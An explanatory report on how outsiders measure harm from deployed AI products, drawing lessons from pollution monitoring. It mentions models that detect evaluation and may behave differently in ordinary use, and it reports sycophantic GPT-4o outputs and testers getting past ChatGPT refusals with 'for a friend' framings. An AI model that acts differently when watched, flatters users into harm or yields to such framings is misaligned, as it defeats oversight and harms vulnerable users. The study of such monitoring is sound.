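# Independent monitoring of harm from deployed AI when developers control the data

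## Why is harm from deployed AI hard to measure from outside?

Independent monitoring of AI is the measurement of harm from AI products by people who neither run nor regulate them. The products are AI systems in real use, such as chatbots, image generators and self-driving cars, and they include the interface, filters and settings that customers encounter as well as the model. An independent monitor may be a university group, a newspaper, a charity or an individual. A developer figure, by contrast, is a number that an AI company publishes or reports about its own system. An official figure is one that a public authority publishes, or one that an operator supplies and the authority relies on.

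Answering most questions about harm means dividing the number of harmful events by the total amount of use, measured in users, outputs or miles. This total is called the denominator, or exposure. Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or outputs in which a given harm occurs. Ten press reports of a chatbot encouraging self-harm would suggest a much higher rate of harm if a thousand people raised the subject with it that year than if ten million did. Outsiders can often find some of the events, but the denominator and most of the events are usually recorded only on the company's servers.

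### What the company records and what everyone else sees

A company that runs a chatbot receives both sides of every conversation. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the civil-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, lists other data the company can receive: timestamps, session identifiers, the system version, error logs, refusals, breaches of the usage policy, and whether the user asked for a second answer or flagged the first. Nicholas read the privacy policies of five leading chatbots and found that all five companies monitored use for breaches of their rules, though some business customers have contracts under which the company keeps no data.

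Companies also run safety classifiers, programs that score conversations for signs of a breach. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It keeps user feedback, including complaints and thumbs-down clicks, for five years. The company behind an image generator likewise holds the prompts and pictures. A self-driving car sends its operator telemetry (remotely collected readings), which the operator can use to work out miles driven and what happened before a crash.

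Outsiders can see only their own conversations with an AI and whatever other people choose to share, which can be very little. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations that spiralled into delusion, had to rely on people who came forward through channels with limited reach, although the AI companies' own publications suggested that many more users were in trouble. Even the users in such conversations are poorly placed to notice the harm. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that someone reading one exchange at a time has little evidence of a drift over months, even when it is apparent in the developer's aggregate data.

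Even with the logs, the company does not necessarily know what harm occurred, because a log ends when the conversation does. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks for an email demanding an unpaid sum. The text is the same whether the user is running a phishing scam or has an awkward debt to collect from an acquaintance. To tell which, somebody would have to find out what happened after the conversation.

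### Testing a model is a different measurement

Much of the published evidence on AI safety comes from tests that developers or outside evaluators run before release, scoring a model on questions or tasks. These tests have the advantage of taking place before anyone gets hurt, but they measure what a model can do under test conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives several reasons why the scores generalize poorly to other conditions. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a score. The tested model may have had fewer attempts or weaker tools than the product will have. Most tests look at one model in isolation, and few involve a representative number of human participants. A chatbot's answers to the same input can also differ from one run to the next, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they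 may behave differently in ordinary use.

In 2024, researchers at the AI Democracy Project tested leading chatbots on US elections and found that they gave wrong registration rules and polling places. Google then stopped its chatbot, Gemini, from answering election questions anywhere in the world. Nicholas argues that outsiders could not tell whether this was a good decision, because they did not know how many people asked Gemini about elections or what they asked. The tests showed that the errors were possible, but judging whether the ban kept more misinformation than useful information from voters required usage data that Google held.

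### Three kinds of information about use

The literature on deployed AI divides the missing information into three kinds. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) pairs each kind with a plain question, and *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes who tends to hold the information.

| Kind | Question | Examples | Usual holder |
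|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage data | Who uses AI? | Number of users; volume of use by sector or region | Model hosts, the firms whose servers run the model |
| Application-level data | How do they use it? | Chat logs, user feedback, records of what AI agents did | Developers of the application, and often the host |
| Impact and incident data | Which harms follow? | Accidents, near-misses, surveys of affected people, employment figures | Scattered among users, affected people, public bodies and the press |

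One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and provides the application. The language-learning app Duolingo Max, by contrast, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, so Duolingo deals with the learner while the host processes the data under an expectation of confidentiality. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, so there may be no central record for a monitor to request. Ziosi and colleagues find that public data of the first two kinds is sparse and unstandardised, apart from some summary statistics that companies release voluntarily.

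The third kind looks like the outsider's natural territory, since harm happens to people and people talk. Several public databases collect news reports of AI incidents. But a count of reports is hard to interpret, for reasons that Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, take from epidemiology. It mixes three quantities, which one can write as a product:

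recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that get reported

If the number of reported incidents doubles, the product may have become twice as dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or newspapers may have started covering it more. A trial search of the AI Incident Database, which gathers news reports, looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found two cases for 2024 and twelve entries for 2025, with the 2025 entries covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. A large part of this increase probably reflects OpenAI's choice to disclose information, since six of the twelve entries concern individual people and one of the others rests on the company's statement about its own users. The figures are therefore not evidence that such conversations became five thousand times more common.

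Vehicle crash filings are a rare case in which Mengesha and colleagues would measure harm directly from an authoritative source. For most other AI products, legal reporting requirements have produced little public information. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to authorities, but it does not require the reports to be pooled or made public. California's frontier AI law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of developers and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches or loss of control, and they do not require the reports to be published either. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

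### The obstacles in NIST AI 800-4

Missing data is one of several obstacles. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) provides the most systematic list. It draws on three workshops that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held in spring 2025 with federal staff, companies, evaluators and academics, and on the Center's review of 87 papers. The paper sorts the results by what one might monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society.

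Five obstacles appear in all six areas. First, trusted methods are lacking. Participants often did not know what to measure, and each incident database applies its own criteria. Second, visibility is poor, because information does not pass along the chain from developer to customer, and staff use AI on personal accounts that their employers cannot see. Third, products change faster than people can check them. Fourth, incentives discourage reporting, because a firm that reports an incident exposes itself while its competitors stay quiet. Fifth, monitoring requires money, computing power and experts who are hard to hire.

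The difficulties specific to each area matter more for harm to individuals. Human interaction has the longest list of difficulties. Participants thought that companies make too little use of the telemetry they have and know too little about who their users are, such as whether a user is a child or a doctor. Pop-up surveys are answered mainly by annoyed users. On large-scale effects, Rao and colleagues discuss harm that is spread over thousands of people and perhaps invisible in any one of them, which an incident report cannot capture. They also quote a participant's complaint that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

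The document collects practitioners' comments and arguments from papers. It does not rank the obstacles or test how much each one matters, and it covers literature only up to June 2025. Many of the complaints it reports come from people inside the organisations that build or use these systems. If they struggle even with access to the logs, outsiders without that access are at a greater disadvantage. The workshops did not settle who should do the monitoring.

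### How far pollution is a guide

Environmental regulators answered a version of that last question by letting several parties measure pollution. The OECD's *Compendium of good practices in promoting, monitoring and enforcing environmental compliance* (2022) lists government inspections, monitoring of the surrounding environment, self-monitoring by firms, and monitoring by citizens. Operators measure their own emissions, often with an instrument in the chimney that runs continuously. Authorities inspect plants and run their own monitoring stations. In the United States, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), tribal, state and local governments design and run most of the networks that sample outdoor air. Independent groups also monitor; in South Korea, the OECD notes, local governments rely heavily on civil monitoring groups to report visible offences.

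Where to measure is a separate question from who measures. EPA's *Basic Information about Air Emissions Monitoring* distinguishes monitoring at the source, meaning the individual plant, from monitoring the ambient air around it. A meter in the chimney shows how much one plant emits, provided the plant maintains the meter and reports truthfully. A station in the town measures the air people breathe, which mixes emissions from every source, so its readings don't show which source the smoke came from.

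Harm from deployed AI, like pollution, can be measured at the source or in the surroundings. The source is the server where the conversation takes place, and the surroundings are the emergency rooms, courts, schools and web pages where the consequences appear. In both fields, the operator has the best instrument and reasons to keep the readings private. Evidence from the surroundings is open to more people but harder to attribute to a particular source. Both fields also use proxies. A plant with a limit on volatile organic compounds may measure carbon monoxide instead, because incomplete combustion produces both. A developer that counts classifier flags is also using a proxy, but no known chemistry links flags to harm, so someone has to check them against real cases.

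The comparison with pollution is weakest when people use AI in private. Anyone with a sampler can measure a factory's smoke from public land, but outsiders can't observe a private conversation between a user's phone and a company's server. The comparison works rather well for AI products whose effects are visible in public, such as a car that crashes on a public road or a faked picture that circulates online. To study chatbots, independent monitors have to create their own conversations through test accounts, which they set up to see how a product treats a certain kind of user, or ask real users for copies of theirs, a method known as data donation. Some systems never reach customers at all, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some of the most consequential deployments take place out of public view.

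Harm from AI also lacks a standard unit of measurement. An air pollution rule specifies what to measure, which technique to use, how often to measure, and over what period to average. For example, a continuous emission monitor might take at least four evenly spaced readings an hour, which are then averaged over three hours or thirty days. Two competent people who follow the rule should get about the same number. Mengesha and colleagues try to supply something comparable for AI with questions of a fixed form: among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many of these events occur per period? This helps a good deal with the denominator, but it cannot make the event as definite as a gram of lead. Two careful readers may well disagree over whether a chatbot "failed to discourage" suicidal thoughts, and no instrument can resolve that disagreement.

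Deployed AI is also harder to track over time than a pollutant. Nitrogen dioxide is the same molecule it was thirty years ago, so old readings remain comparable if the methods do. But a company can update a chatbot between an outsider's first and second samples, or change a filter and leave the model alone. The developer can check its logs to see which version answered, while the outsider may not know that anything changed. A finding that was right in March may describe a product that is no longer available in June.

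Better technique alone will not solve the problem of privacy. People tell chatbots about medical worries, sexual matters and their employers' secrets, and times and other details can sometimes identify them even after their names are removed. Researchers who collect generated images may end up holding child sexual abuse material, which exposes them to legal liability. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. For example, researchers at Berkeley once used some 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations to train a rival chatbot for about $300. Summary statistics protect users better than raw logs do, but they lose detail, and the company decides how to summarise. EU law gives approved researchers a route to internal data at very large online services. Stein and Dunlop want governments to do more monitoring, but they also warn that government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom,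 a problem that public air-quality monitoring does not raise.

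## How did independent monitors find pollution that went unreported?

Independent monitors have found unreported pollution by driving cars with instruments in the boot, working backwards from operators' records, measuring gas from aircraft and satellites, and collecting air samples beside factory fences. The operators did not volunteer any help, although a law obliged them to provide the records.

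### Road tests of Volkswagen diesels

US regulators certify a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published speed profile while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American test, FTP-75, lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km. In the early 2010s, no US rule required anyone to test passenger cars' emissions on the road as well.

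European researchers had already found diesel cars emitting, on average, four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides on certain road routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired West Virginia University to test diesels under American driving conditions. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars, two from rental agencies and one from a private owner. Their report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, labels the cars Vehicles A, B and C, but slides from CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre, identify them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The slides also list the project's award as about $69,000.

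The team fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system, which samples the exhaust and measures its flow rate and the concentration of each gas. Multiplying concentration by flow gives grams per second, and dividing the total grams by the distance driven gives grams per kilometre. The drivers covered five routes: a Los Angeles motorway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road with about 1,000 metres of climb. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

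A bad reading could have come from a faulty car or a faulty instrument, so the team checked for both. They scanned the cars' computers for fault codes and found none. They calibrated the analysers with gases of known concentration and rechecked them before and after every route. They also ran the Passat on rollers at the California Air Resources Board's certification laboratory, where the portable system and the laboratory's equipment measured the same exhaust. The two systems' nitrogen oxide readings agreed to within about 10% in each phase of the test and 19% on the weighted average.

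| Car | Official laboratory test (g/km) | Average by road route (g/km) | Multiple of the 0.043 g/km limit on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 | 0.61–1.51 | 15–35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 | 0.34–0.82 | 5–20 |
| BMW X5 | not tested | 0.05–0.41 | around 1, but about 10 on the mountain road |

An instrument error of 19% is far too small to explain a 15-fold difference. Comparing each Volkswagen's road emissions with its laboratory result was more damaging. In San Diego the Jetta emitted 1.48 g/km, about 67 times its laboratory result. Starting with warm engines even gave the road runs an advantage, since the official test includes a cold start, when emissions are normally highest.

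Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars and limited their conclusions to those cars. They did not establish why the Passat did so much worse than the BMW, which had similar exhaust treatment, but suggested that its catalyst might be too small or that the car might be set to use less of the fluid the catalyst needs. ICCT (2014) pooled these results with European ones, for a total of 15 cars and 97 trips. Neither the manufacturers' own in-use tests nor the government's spot checks of a few dozen vehicles a year had revealed a problem. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained defeat devices, after federal and Californian regulators demanded an explanation, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected US vehicles at about 590,000 and their emissions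 at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

### How the cars recognised a test

The defeat device in this case was software that reduced the emission controls whenever the car was not being tested. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out its logic from the engine computer's code, which they obtained from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who trade such files. The function had an innocuous name, the "acoustic condition".

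1. When the engine started, the software checked the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. The limits were so wide that almost any ordinary start fell within them. The software then treated the trip as a possible test.
2. Once the car passed a set speed, the software began to track the time elapsed and the distance covered.
3. It compared these with up to seven pairs of curves. Each pair set an upper and a lower bound on how far a car should have travelled at each moment, and several pairs closely matched official test cycles.
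4. If the car strayed outside a pair of curves, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out all of them, it switched the engine to its normal driving settings, which could change the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust fed back into the engine.

Other conditions, such as a count of engine revolutions, could end test mode. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes EPA's violation notice, which also mentions the position of the steering wheel. A car on rollers rarely needs to be steered.

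The software was designed to err toward assuming that a test was under way. If it mistook a drive to the shops for a test, the car ran clean for a few minutes and the company lost very little, whereas mistaking a test for ordinary driving would have meant failing certification. Repeating the official test more carefully would therefore never have exposed the cars, however good the instruments. Contag and colleagues found a cruder version in the Fiat 500X. The European test at the time took less than 20 minutes, and the car's software cut back one of the pollution controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started.

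After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested nearly 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the emissions limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Most of the manufacturers of these models did not hide the software and argued that legal exemptions covered it. A road test can measure the gap between laboratory and road emissions, but determining whether that gap amounts to cheating requires the code, an admission or a court ruling.

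### Sewage spills in the operator's own records

Independent monitors cannot rent a sewage works and test it themselves. In England, companies run the works and largely report on themselves, and the best evidence of unreported spills came from the companies' own files.

English treatment plants may release untreated sewage into rivers when heavy rain overwhelms them, provided they keep treating a minimum flow set by their permit. The excess goes into storm tanks, which overflow when full. Since 2016, companies have reported the overflows they detect with event duration monitors, which log when a discharge starts and stops. There was little evidence of overflows from earlier years. In *Detection of untreated sewage discharges to watercourses using machine learning*, Hammond, Suttie and colleagues (2021) set out to identify those earlier overflows at two plants belonging to one company, using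 data the company had collected for another purpose.

Sewage plants have to meter the treated water they release. On an ordinary day the flow is low overnight, peaks after mid-morning and has a smaller peak in the evening, as people wash, cook and flush. When a plant is spilling, the excess goes into the river and the curve of treated flow goes flat. The researchers used environmental information requests to obtain flow readings taken every 15 minutes between 2009 and 2020, giving them more than 8,000 daily curves.

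For 917 of those days they also had reliable spill records. They labelled a day as a spill if the monitor had logged at least three hours of discharge, and trained a standard machine-learning classifier to tell the two kinds of curve apart. When given a random spill day and a random normal day, the classifier scored the spill day as the more likely spill more than 96% of the time. They then applied it to 7,160 earlier days on which the operator had reported no spills. It flagged 926 of them, 640 at the smaller plant and 286 at the larger.

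Storm tank alarm records, which the company had also handed over, corroborated spills on 455 of the flagged days. At the larger plant, the researchers also tested the classifier on 87 later days for which they had spill records, and it agreed with the monitor on 93% of them. The longest apparent spill, about 60 days in the winter of 2013–14, coincided with a complaint from a member of the public about sewage fungus in the stream. Environment Agency officers visited, found the fungus along 1.5 km of watercourse and classed the incident as serious, but nobody was prosecuted.

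Some of the flags must still be wrong. On its training data, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of normal days at the smaller plant and 2% at the larger. Most days are normal, so even these low error rates produce many false alarms. If the same rates held in the earlier years, roughly 220 of the 926 flags would be false alarms, and the classifier would also have missed some real spills. The total is a fair guide to the scale of the problem, but a single flag is a poor basis for accusing anyone of a spill on a particular day.

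The smaller plant also seems to have spilled too early. Its permit required it to keep treating 50.5 litres a second before discharging. Of 274 spills that the company's monitor had logged since late 2018, 141 began when the measured flow was less than 80% of that. However, the meter measured the flow leaving treatment, while the permit condition applies to the flow entering it, which the permits did not require the company to record. The two flows are closely related, but the readings may not count as legal proof.

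The researchers studied only two of about 3,800 plants, and chose them partly because the data existed, so their results cannot be used to estimate a national figure. A classifier trained on one plant did not work convincingly on the other, so each new plant may need its own training data. The curves also do not show how much sewage escaped or how it affected the river.

### Self-monitoring in 2026

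The method also depends on honest records. Since 2009 English water companies have had to test their own treated wastewater and report the results to the Environment Agency. Geographical's *The whistleblower who says England's pollution watchdog buried the evidence* (2026) describes charges brought in July 2026 against the former chief executive of Southern Water and three former colleagues. Prosecutors allege that between 2012 and 2017 the company removed wastewater in tankers so that there was too little flow to sample, which meant the test did not count as a failure. If that is true, anyone who relied on the company's results would have repeated the deception.

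The Environment Agency's *Anglian Water EPA data report 2025* (2026) still scores companies on how fully they report their own pollution incidents. According to figures cited by Hammond and colleagues, companies reported between 62% and 84% of known incidents in 2018, and the public and other third parties reported the rest, but these figures don't include incidents that nobody noticed.

Outsiders have more data than they did in 2021 because water companies now supply discharge data in real time. Campaigners at Surfers Against Sewage used it to count 117,001 hours of discharges from 1,165 overflows near popular swimming spots between mid-May and 21 July 2026 (Morning Star, *Water companies have breached official guidance on discharging sewage*, 2026). But the data can arrive late. One analysis found that more than 50,000 discharges were reported outside the legal time limit in six months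 (Heath, *England’s water companies in the first half of 2026 have failed to*, 2026). In November Parliament's EFRA Committee called for "sufficient verification of data supplied by companies" (*Reforming the water sector*, 2026). The committee also wants the planned new water regulator to have clear duties to inspect and monitor the companies' plants (*Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting*, 2026). The government had yet to introduce the bill that would create the regulator.

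The present regulator, the Environment Agency, also faces accusations. Robert Forrester, a former employee, told Geographical that the agency had spent years obstructing investigations and burying evidence. No court or inquiry is reported to have tested these allegations. The article also quotes an agency spokesperson, who said the agency takes its duty to protect the environment "very seriously" and promised to prosecute anyone accused of a serious offence. However, that statement was about the Southern Water charges and did not address Forrester's allegations.

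### Methane from the air

For national inventories, officials usually calculate methane emissions by counting the country's wells, valves and compressors and multiplying each count by an emission factor, the average leak rate in a sample of equipment. This works well enough if most equipment leaks about as much as the average, but in oil and gas fields a few very large leaks, from an open tank hatch or a flare that has gone out, make up much of the total. A small sample of equipment in normal working order will probably include none of them.

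Methane absorbs sunlight at certain infrared wavelengths. A spectrometer on an aircraft or satellite measures the sunlight reflected from the ground, and the amount missing at those wavelengths indicates how much methane the light passed through. Analysts subtract the normal background, add up the excess gas in the plume and convert it into a rate of emission:

emission rate = excess mass in the plume × wind speed ÷ length of the plume

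If a plume 500 metres long contains 100 kg of extra methane and the wind is blowing at 3 metres a second, the source is emitting 0.6 kg a second, or a little over two tonnes an hour. If the true wind speed was 4 metres a second, the answer rises by a third, so any error in the wind speed causes a proportional error in the emissions estimate. Other research flights sample air upwind and downwind of a gas field and calculate its emissions from the difference in methane.

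Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2023) tested these methods in *Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection and quantification of onshore methane emissions* by releasing metered amounts of methane in a desert without telling the analysts how much. Five teams analysed satellite data and correctly identified 71% of the releases. Three-quarters of their estimates fell within 50% of the metered amount. That is less precise than a car exhaust test, but adequate for finding a source missing from the inventory.

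Independent measurements found much more methane than US government estimates showed. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) used ground measurements at individual facilities, checked against aircraft data, to estimate US emissions for 2015 at 13 million tonnes, about 60% above EPA's inventory. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) covered six regions with about half of the country's onshore oil production and 29% of its gas. Losses averaged 2.95% of the gas produced, roughly three times the rate implied by the government inventory, and ranged from 0.75% to 9.63% across regions. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites accounted for more than half of all well-site emissions, a pattern that an average leak rate represents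 poorly. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, flew a spectrometer over 12 oil and gas basins in 2023 and reported emissions more than four times EPA's estimate.

These ratios do not show that the gap grew from 1.6 to four, because the studies covered different places and years, and the later ones concentrated on producing regions, where losses are likely to be higher than in the supply chain as a whole. Daytime flights can also overstate annual emissions. Vaughn and colleagues (2018) studied an Arkansas gas field where workers carried out a maintenance job that vents gas mostly around midday, when the research aircraft were overhead. Much of the apparent discrepancy there came from comparing emissions during those hours with an annual average. This effect seems unlikely to explain a factor of three across six regions and 15 survey campaigns.

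The International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2025* estimated that the global energy sector emits about 80% more methane than countries report to the United Nations. The estimate comes partly from a model that draws on satellite detections. The UN Environment Programme now sends satellite alerts about large plumes to the governments and companies concerned. In October 2025 it reported that recipients had responded to 12% of the alerts, up from 1% a year earlier.

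Satellites miss many leaks. In the desert test, the satellites that survey wide areas detected nothing smaller than 1.4 tonnes an hour, and a field can have thousands of leaks below that. This kind of measurement doesn't work through cloud or in darkness, and a single pass cannot show whether a leak lasts an hour or a year. Satellites can also fail. The Environmental Defense Fund and its partners launched their own satellite, MethaneSAT, in March 2024 and lost contact with it in June 2025.

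### Air samples in a bucket

In 1994 the Unocal refinery at Rodeo, California, leaked a chemical solution over its neighbours for 16 days. Edward Masry, a lawyer for residents, commissioned an air sampler that they could afford to use themselves. The sampler is a plastic bucket with a tight lid and an inert plastic bag inside. A small pump sucks the air out of the bucket, which makes the bag fill with outside air through a valve in a few minutes. The resident closes the valve and sends the bag to a commercial laboratory, where technicians separate the gases and identify each by its mass. Regulators use the same kind of analysis. *Community Environmental Policing* (O'Rourke and Macey, 2003) describes how the idea spread.

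Groups had "sniffers", who raised the alarm when the air smelled bad, and "samplers", who then collected air with the bucket. The usual checks are duplicate samples, a bag of clean air to show whether the bag or the journey has contaminated the contents, and a signed record of everyone who handled the samples. The bags leak slowly and give off traces of a few chemicals, so the laboratory has to test for sulphur gases within a day or so and for most other gases within about three days.

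The laboratory can measure a chemical only above its detection limit, which is about one part per billion for many solvents and fuels in a bag. For benzene, that is about 3.2 micrograms per cubic metre. EPA associates lifetime exposure to 0.13 to 0.45 micrograms per cubic metre with one extra cancer per million people. A bag in which the laboratory finds no benzene may therefore hold several times that concentration, so a clean result does not show residents that their air is safe. The bucket is good at detecting a plume, when concentrations reach tens or hundreds of times the detection limit.

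Independent monitors have found many cases of unreported pollution. For *Air concentrations of volatile compounds near oil and gas production*, Macey and colleagues (2014) trained volunteers in five states to sample the air where they noticed fumes or symptoms. The volunteers took bucket samples and, for formaldehyde, longer passive samples. Eight chemicals exceeded federal health guidelines in at least some samples, most often benzene, formaldehyde and hydrogen sulphide. In Norco, Louisiana, residents of the Diamond neighbourhood used buckets in their campaign against the Shell plant next door, and in 2002 Shell agreed to buy their homes. The residents had also sued, protested and lobbied shareholders by then, so we can't tell how much the samples contributed to Shell's decision.

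Regulators have been harder to persuade. *Buckets of Resistance* (Ottinger, 2010) shows how officials and company experts in Louisiana set bucket results aside because the air standards were averages over many hours or a whole year, and a bag holds a few minutes of air. The objection is partly sound, because samples taken when the air stinks capture the worst moments and reveal little about the average. But residents were complaining about those moments, and the official averages revealed little about them. Where several plants are close together, working out where the fumes came from also takes wind records or a chemical that only one plant uses.

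### What each method required

The road tests and the methane flights both measured emissions that outsiders could detect without the company's permission. Anyone could rent a Jetta and test its exhaust, and anyone with the money can fly over a gas field or buy satellite images of it. The costs range from $69,000 for the West Virginia project to tens of millions of dollars for a satellite. The monitors also needed a published official number to compare with their own, which was a legal limit for the road tests and an emissions inventory for the methane flights.

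The sewage study depended on a legal right to records. The law allows 20 working days to answer a request for environmental information, but in practice this can double, and one company accepted requests only in writing. Hammond and colleagues needed "a protracted period" of requests before they could begin. They could obtain only what the company had chosen or been required to record, which did not include the flow into treatment.

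Bucket sampling depended on people who lived close enough to smell the plant and were at home when it released pollution. Physical proximity also made it possible to sample tap water in Flint, run an air monitor on the roof of the US embassy in Beijing, and document the gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis. Proximity is the cheapest form of access and probably the easiest to obstruct. Louisiana, where the buckets had some of their best-known results, has since passed a law restricting what community groups may do with their air data.

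## What can outsiders observe without the developer's data?

An independent monitor can gather evidence in five ways without the developer's records. It can collect AI outputs that people post publicly, question a product from test accounts, ask users for copies of their chats, gather reports from people who think an AI system harmed them, or search records that hospitals, schools, police and insurers keep for their own purposes. Nearly all of these methods can show that a harm occurs, but it is much harder to show how common the harm is or that the AI system caused it.

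### Outputs that appear in public

The simplest procedure is to choose a website, search it for AI outputs or posts describing them, save the results with their dates, and sort them by type of harm. This works best when the outputs are public from the start. For example, the chatbot Grok generated and shared roughly 3 million sexualised images on the social network X in under two weeks, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*.

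For most chatbots, outsiders can find only what users choose to post. Such posts were enough to reveal a problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had not spotted the problem before release and learned of it from the complaints.

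OpenAI's users were partly lucky that the fault got a quick response. It affected almost everyone and led to funny or outrageous posts, some from people who had provoked the chatbot on purpose. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises that seemed to involve ChatGPT. Many of these had been going on for weeks, so the update could not explain them all. The stories reached national magazines but never dominated social media in the same way, and Dai and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why no comparably quick response followed.

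Researchers can also count posts over time. In a later study of the forum r/ChatGPT, Dai and colleagues found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Somebody watching the forum could have seen the increase almost as it happened. But it may have occurred because more people were using ChatGPT this way or because users had become more willing to talk about it, and only usage data could show which.

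Outsiders can collect public AI outputs without the developer's permission, just as the methane flights don't need the operator's, but they see only what becomes public. Aircraft miss small leaks, and social media searches miss failures that are too dull or embarrassing to post. Methane analysts can use wind speed to calculate an emission rate from a plume, but there is no formula for calculating a rate of harm from the number of posts.

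### Test accounts and scripted prompts

Researchers can learn what a chatbot tells a 13-year-old in private by registering as a 13-year-old themselves. They invent a persona, open an account with the matching age, work through a list of prompts and label the replies. *Fake Friend* (2025), from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, used three ChatGPT accounts: for a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy interested in alcohol and drugs. The researchers allowed up to two hours for each persona's 20 prompts and followed up the chatbot's own suggestions. When ChatGPT refused a request, they got round the refusal by saying the request was "for a friend" or "for a presentation".

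The researchers labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. ChatGPT gave the depressed girl advice on self-harm within two minutes and suicide notes within 72 minutes. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed plans for it.

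The best-known number in *Fake Friend*, 53%, comes from an experiment separate from the tests on the teenagers' accounts. The researchers sent all 60 prompts 20 times each through the API, which lets software query the model directly, and labelled 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful. The 53% therefore describes the model more than the product a teenager would use. The account tests did use the product, but there were too few of them to give a rate.

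The 1,200 responses also provide less information than 1,200 independent tests would, because they come from only 60 prompts. The margin of error would be about three percentage points either way if the responses were independent, and about 13 points if all 20 responses to each prompt received the same verdict. The real margin is between the two, and it applies only to prompts like those the researchers wrote.

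*Fake Friend* shows that a 13-year-old who asked its test questions could get harmful answers. Critics of such tests correctly object that researchers' prompts are not typical of what teenagers type, so the failure rate doesn't measure how common harmful answers are. If one teenage conversation in a thousand resembles the prompts in *Fake Friend*, a 53% failure rate would mean about five harmful conversations in every 10,000. If one in 50 resembles them, it would mean about 106. OpenAI has the data to narrow that range, but the Center does not.

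Later tests by the Center show how much the rate depends on the prompts. For *The Illusion of AI Safety*, its researchers sent 120 prompts each to GPT-5 and GPT-4o (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). According to slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), 53% of GPT-5's responses were harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's rate had been 53% in *Fake Friend*, so new prompts, perhaps together with changes to the model, lowered it by ten points. In November 2026 the Center reported that 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when testers used simple tricks to get round refusals (Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, 2026). The fall from 53% to 41% can be read as progress only if the two tests used the same prompts and the same channel.

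Comparisons between products are more reliable. In late 2025 the Center and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys and gave ten chatbots the same 18 scenarios about planning violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The security professionals' association ASIS International reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. Because all ten chatbots received the same scenarios, unusual prompts can hardly explain differences that large.

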